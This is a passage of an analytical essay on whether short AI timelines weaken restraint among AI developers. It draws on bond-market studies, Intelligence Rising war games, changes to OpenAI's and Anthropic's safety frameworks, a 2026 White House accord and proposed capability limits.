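If belief in short timelines changes how people behave, the effect might show up in financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon have less reason to save, and less saving means higher interest rates. In the blog post that the paper grew out of, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong about it.

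Halperin gave an update in March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real interest rate had risen to 2.75%, its highest in 20 to 25 years, but it was still within its historical range and far below what Halperin would expect if investors foresaw growth of 30% a year. People in San Francisco, however, were committing tens of billions of dollars and their careers to the belief that such growth was close. This fits the idea that leaders have shorter timelines than most of the people who could punish them.

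Later research makes interest rates harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. On the simple theory, good news about AI should have pushed yields up.

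Investors may have concluded that growth would be slower, or that an extreme outcome had become less likely. If the second explanation is right, the average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, which is far smaller than the hazards that matter here. But other mechanisms could produce the same fall in interest rates. In a model by Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi mention that this can happen when the gains go to owners of risky assets while the households that buy safe bonds expect to become poorer.

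The result also depends on which releases are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When these releases are included, the total effect of AI releases on yields is hard to distinguish from zero. The bond market seems to react to AI, but we can't infer from its reaction when investors expect transformative AI to arrive.

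The technology firms' spending is better evidence that people act on their expectations, though competition and the hope of profit explain it at least as well as short timelines do. But it isn't evidence about restraint, because a company that borrows to build a data centre is relying on courts, customers and lenders to be there for years. Someone who thought others would soon lose the power to respond might not worry about the debt.

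### What players did in 43 war games

War games come closer to the behaviour in question. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and several AI companies as they compete to build radically transformative AI. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and nearly all included some people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

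In almost every game, a facilitator asked the team about to deploy the final system whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. Companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it near the end. Negotiations in the last stage, under time pressure, usually failed. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with the resources to cheat chose to do so.

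The last-minute breaches look very much like restraint collapsing as the end approaches, and the known end probably explains them better than short timelines or rivalry does. The end was built into the rules, so everyone knew that the game was nearly over and that nobody would punish them the next day. The players were also competing to win, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no comparison group that expected AI to arrive slowly, so their games can't separate the effect of short timelines from that of rivalry.

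Another weakness of the evidence is that it consists of what three facilitators, who also co-wrote the paper, remembered of games they had run, with written notes for only 17 of the 43. Many players came from groups already worried about AI, so one would expect them to be cautious, which makes their unanimous refusal to wait more striking. Some games ended better, with groups pausing development before reaching the most advanced systems. The best results came when teams had recognised the danger early, built trust over several game years and agreed on thorough verification. All of this happened while plenty of the game was left.

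### Commitments loosened and commitments sought

The real developers have also loosened some of their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what safeguards its models need. The new version lets OpenAI adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Competition explains this clause much better than timelines do, since the clause would make just as much sense if AGI were fifty years away. It is close to a trigger strategy, in which OpenAI keeps up its safeguards as long as its rivals keep up theirs.

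Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept pace, whatever its rivals did. It argued that the world might end up less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, also pointed to how quickly AI was advancing. Timelines are part of the explanation, because a pause is a greater disadvantage when a few months could decide the race. But a developer with no close rivals could have kept the promise however fast AI advanced, so competition again seems to be the main cause.

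Both companies published their changes and gave reasons, which a company preparing to exploit people who still trusted the old promise would not do. So neither change amounts to a leader betraying others' trust because it believes nobody will be able to respond. But the changes did make it easier for rivals to expect less restraint from each other, and in the example of Carla and Dan that expectation was enough to end restraint.

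By the middle of the year there was little to counter this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, held back only by money and physical limits. Ferguson found little sign of an arms control agreement.

On 29 September, the leading American companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their internal controls to follow in January. These are monitoring arrangements, much as Fearon would expect from parties who are not yet sure they could enforce anything stronger. Publicity probably explains the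 accord best, since a company that refused to sign would have stood out, and one that signed gave up little because the commitments were voluntary. If the auditors get real access, though, the accord could help detect breaches sooner, which strengthens restraint whatever the companies' timelines are.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal. The Next Web reported that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Short timelines explain this episode better than any of the others, because nobody needs such limits unless they expect to reach them. The limits would also increase restraint, as one would predict of leaders who take the danger of losing control seriously. Competition also shapes the proposal, since OpenAI is asking its rivals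 to accept the same limits.

OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that it would push developers towards other training methods, and that they could easily game it. On Fearon's test, the companies may still be working out whether they could monitor a limit, or they may have begun to bargain in earnest, because the measure they choose will determine whose models reach the limit first.
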